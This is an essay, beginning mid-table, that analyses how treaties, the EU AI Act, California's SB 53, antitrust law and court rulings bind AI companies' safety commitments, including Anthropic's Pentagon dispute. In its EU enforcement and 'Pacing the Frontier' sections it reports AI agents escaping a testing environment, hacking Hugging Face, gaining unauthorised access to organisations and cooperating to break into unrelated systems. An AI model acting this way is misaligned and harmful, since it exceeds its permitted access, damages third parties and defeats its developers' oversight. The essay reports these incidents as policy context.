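| Can a rival take its place? | Yes, if customers can switch | No other state can regulate its territory, but a rival can overtake it |

### Companies have substitutes and states have excuses

The last row matters most to a firm. Anthropic controls only what it sells, but Congress could bind every supplier and the customer too, for instance by forbidding federal agencies from using anyone's model for a given purpose.

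Governments can also restrain companies quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Investors could not reverse this by threatening to sell their shares. But the government acted under few published rules, and it could lift the restrictions as abruptly as it had imposed them. A treaty would oblige it to keep restrictions in place even when it would rather lift them.

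Other countries would have trouble enforcing a state's commitment to limit its AI development. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, citing national security. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2022 that the security exception in trade law did not cover them. The US government answered that no panel could review its judgement of its own security, and refused to remove the tariffs. It then appealed to an appeals body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Several trading partners had retaliated with tariffs of their own, but a company that ignored a court would soon face much heavier penalties. A government that wanted to exceed an AI limit could make the same argument about security, and frontier AI is easier to connect with national security than steel is.

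Elections are another weakness. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, and every change of president since then has reversed its position. President Obama joined without a Senate vote, but a vote might not have helped. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, and President George W. Bush still withdrew from it on his own authority. Congress can try to make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from taking the country out of NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but Congress could attach a similar one to an AI treaty. China's leaders change less often, but it has no independent court or opposition party that could hold them to a treaty.

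New leadership may be a smaller threat to companies' commitments than it seems. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge under the chief executive who made it.

### How a treaty would reach a company

A treaty would bind governments, but a chief executive who wants to refuse an investor needs a duty that binds the company. That requires a domestic law, a regulator willing to enforce it, and a penalty large enough to matter.

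American courts can enforce some treaties directly, but many others only after Congress passes a statute. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The US government accepted that this ruling bound it under international law. Yet in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without a statute, and that the president could not order Texas to comply. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, a few months later. If the United States ratified an AI treaty of this type and Congress passed no statute, American companies could train models that the treaty forbade, putting the country in breach, without breaking American law.

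The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the statute implementing it. The regulations requiring chemical companies to declare their activities and admit inspectors took over a year more. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time, so an AI treaty would need a statute ready at ratification. Congress also added its own exceptions, which let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and prohibit inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Legislators could weaken an AI treaty in the same way without formally rejecting any of its terms.

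A regulator may then lack the staff or the will to act. When Trump paused foreign bribery cases, the treaty and the statute both stayed in force, but companies had much less reason to fear prosecution.

If the law is enforceable, a company has stronger grounds to resist pressure from investors and customers. Investors may press directors to drop a voluntary policy simply because it costs money. But in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors may not knowingly break the law even when doing so would be profitable. As a judge there wrote in 2011, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Customers also lose leverage, because courts generally won't enforce a contract to do something illegal. Refusing a customer can still fail if the law does not cover the request, the penalty is smaller than the lost business, or the customer can buy from a country outside the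 treaty, as happened with bribery.

### Penalties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act shows how the later steps might work, although it does not implement an international treaty. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

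Fines of this size could change a company's decision. Suppose a customer worth €200 million asks a company with a turnover of €40 billion to skip a risk assessment that the Act requires. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying that, the expected cost is €240 million, so it should refuse even if it is certain to lose the customer. An investor could make the same calculation and stop pressing the company to skip the assessment.

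It is still unknown whether the Commission would impose such a fine, and none had become public by early December. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic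 model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the duties apply to models on the European market, while both incidents happened during testing. The Act also sets no ceiling on training, and it exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. The EU faces competitive pressure too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly to make European business more competitive.

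California's SB 53 is narrower and much cheaper to break. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, refusing a customer worth $200 million would be worthwhile only if less than 0.5 percent of the business could move elsewhere. Bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine.

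Still, SB 53 does something that a voluntary policy cannot. A company that secretly ignores its published framework breaks the law, even if the framework goes further than the statute requires. The company may rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So an investor who dislikes a safeguard can no longer ask the company to skip it quietly, though the investor can still ask for a rewrite. (Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law does not automatically enforce everything in the latter.)

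### Why companies ask for rules

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories cited intense competitive pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

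A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman said that the attack had forced the company to pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A law covering all the companies would be one way out of the dilemma that Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the letter called for the means to slow development without proposing a speed, so a signatory could support it and still oppose any particular limit.

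Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific that September. He argued for slowing down because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face attack had cooperated to break into systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

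Amodei's essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order and which require commitments from different parties. Anthropic could commit to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators, on its own. The second step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Only states can arrange the third step, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, especially China's.

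In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a power to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

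Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days, so the proposed legal wait is about four to six times as long. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference roughly indicates how much further the company would go if its competitors had to do the same. The longer wait would also make a purely American law hard to pass. If American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, two or three waits of 90 days could use up the whole lead, assuming that Chinese developers kept working at full speed and did not depend on American advances. The American government would then face competitive pressure of its own, and might need China's agreement before it could grant the companies' request.

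### The antitrust obstacle

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But even if all these companies wanted to slow down, Anthropic's lawyers might advise it against making such a deal with the others, for reasons Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. A deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of a deal to stop developing and releasing products.

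The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considered a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product. Verification, duties to notify and penalties for cheating would make a pause more credible to competitors, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

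Even a court willing to hear a justification might reject one based on safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, since most of the people in danger are not the companies' customers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal prosecutors promised not to.

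A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Felstead thought such a statute unlikely in the near term and suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could meanwhile issue guidance on safety agreements. Guidance would help more with evaluations and shared warnings than with a full pause, because companies would still have reason to fear private lawsuits. Felstead also warned against a general antitrust exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

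### Whose interests would the law serve?

When Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Critics did so, including David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs cannot enter the market. A rule that a model must pass safety tests before release would be hardest on developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because these developers cannot withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after release.

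Critics can also point to Anthropic's record. In 2024 it first opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. After legislators amended the bill, partly as Anthropic had asked, the company said that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* called this waffling. The amendments may explain the change in position, but a company that favours regulation in general and hesitates over a particular bill gives people reason to be suspicious.

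A proposal can be good even if the company making it benefits from it. DuPont expected to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs, and the limit still protected the ozone layer. The more important question is whether a rule burdens small competitors more than the danger justifies. SB 53's thresholds exempt small developers from most of its duties, and a cap on very large training runs would mainly affect the companies that can afford them. Restrictions on open models are harder to defend this way, because there is a safety case for them but they would also benefit the leading companies commercially. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models. Legislators could reduce the concern about self-interest by having someone other than the leading companies write the tests.

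In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace at all. He granted that Amodei was probably sincere, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and had not delayed its stock market listing. He expected Anthropic to change its proposals whenever they got in its way. He also thought evaluators embedded in AI companies would fail without government force behind them. Banks accept examiners because the law requires them to. Evaluators who earn a fraction of the salaries around them, however, may end up applying for jobs at the company they are examining. He compared such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

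This objection is strong against relying on evaluators whom a company has invited, but weaker against Amodei's call for governments to make the access compulsory. He went further in that direction in his November essay. He also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed, and said that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly supported both positions. A company that wanted only a friendly regulator would be unlikely to ask for them. Karpf could still reply that the industry's richest companies will have the most influence over the details of a bill, and that Congress will need their expertise to write it.

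### When the government makes the demand

So far the state has been the firm's protector, but in early 2026 it was the customer applying the pressure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI had made possible. Both bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could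 neither enforce them technically nor see how the Department used the model.

On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In an open letter quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff at two of those vendors accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and said this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

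Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

In the earlier worked example, a firm that refused a customer lost only the business that could move elsewhere, *sg*. A government can add a punishment, *P*, so a firm is better off refusing only if the expected penalty for yielding, *qF*, exceeds *sg* + *P*. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the contract was worth, though the company may have hoped that courts would block the measures.

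The courts have so far disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one law, along with the measures against Anthropic's other government and contractor business. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that a senior official had emailed Anthropic the day after finalising the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. But she accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

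On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covered anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Department feared a future version might refuse to work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

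Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November summary listed the case as still open.

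### What a treaty would have changed

Suppose the United States had already ratified a treaty against weapons that attack without human approval, and Congress had written it into domestic law for both the armed forces and their suppliers. Anthropic could then have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause without permitting its models to be used in such weapons. The Pentagon's other vendors could not lawfully have permitted this either, and each would have known that the others were bound too, which is the assurance the employees sought with their letter. The Pentagon would also have found it harder to call Anthropic a security risk for refusing to help it break the law. At present the Pentagon relies mainly on its own 2023 directive, which calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and which it can rewrite.

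The treaty would still have left the government considerable freedom, however. Its own lawyers would have decided, often in secret, whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Anthropic could not have challenged uses hidden from it, and a foreign inspector would have been even less likely to see them. The administration could also have left the treaty or asked Congress to change the law. A treaty that limited only training, as most of the MIRI draft does, would not have affected the dispute.

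Domestic surveillance is even harder to limit by treaty. China loses nothing when the American government watches Americans, so it would have little reason to negotiate a ban or to retaliate if the United States broke one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, already forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but the Senate declared that its main articles would have no direct effect in American courts. Anthropic would have gained more from an ordinary act of Congress restricting AI surveillance. Such a law would not need a rival's consent, because a government can stop spying on its own citizens without falling behind other countries.
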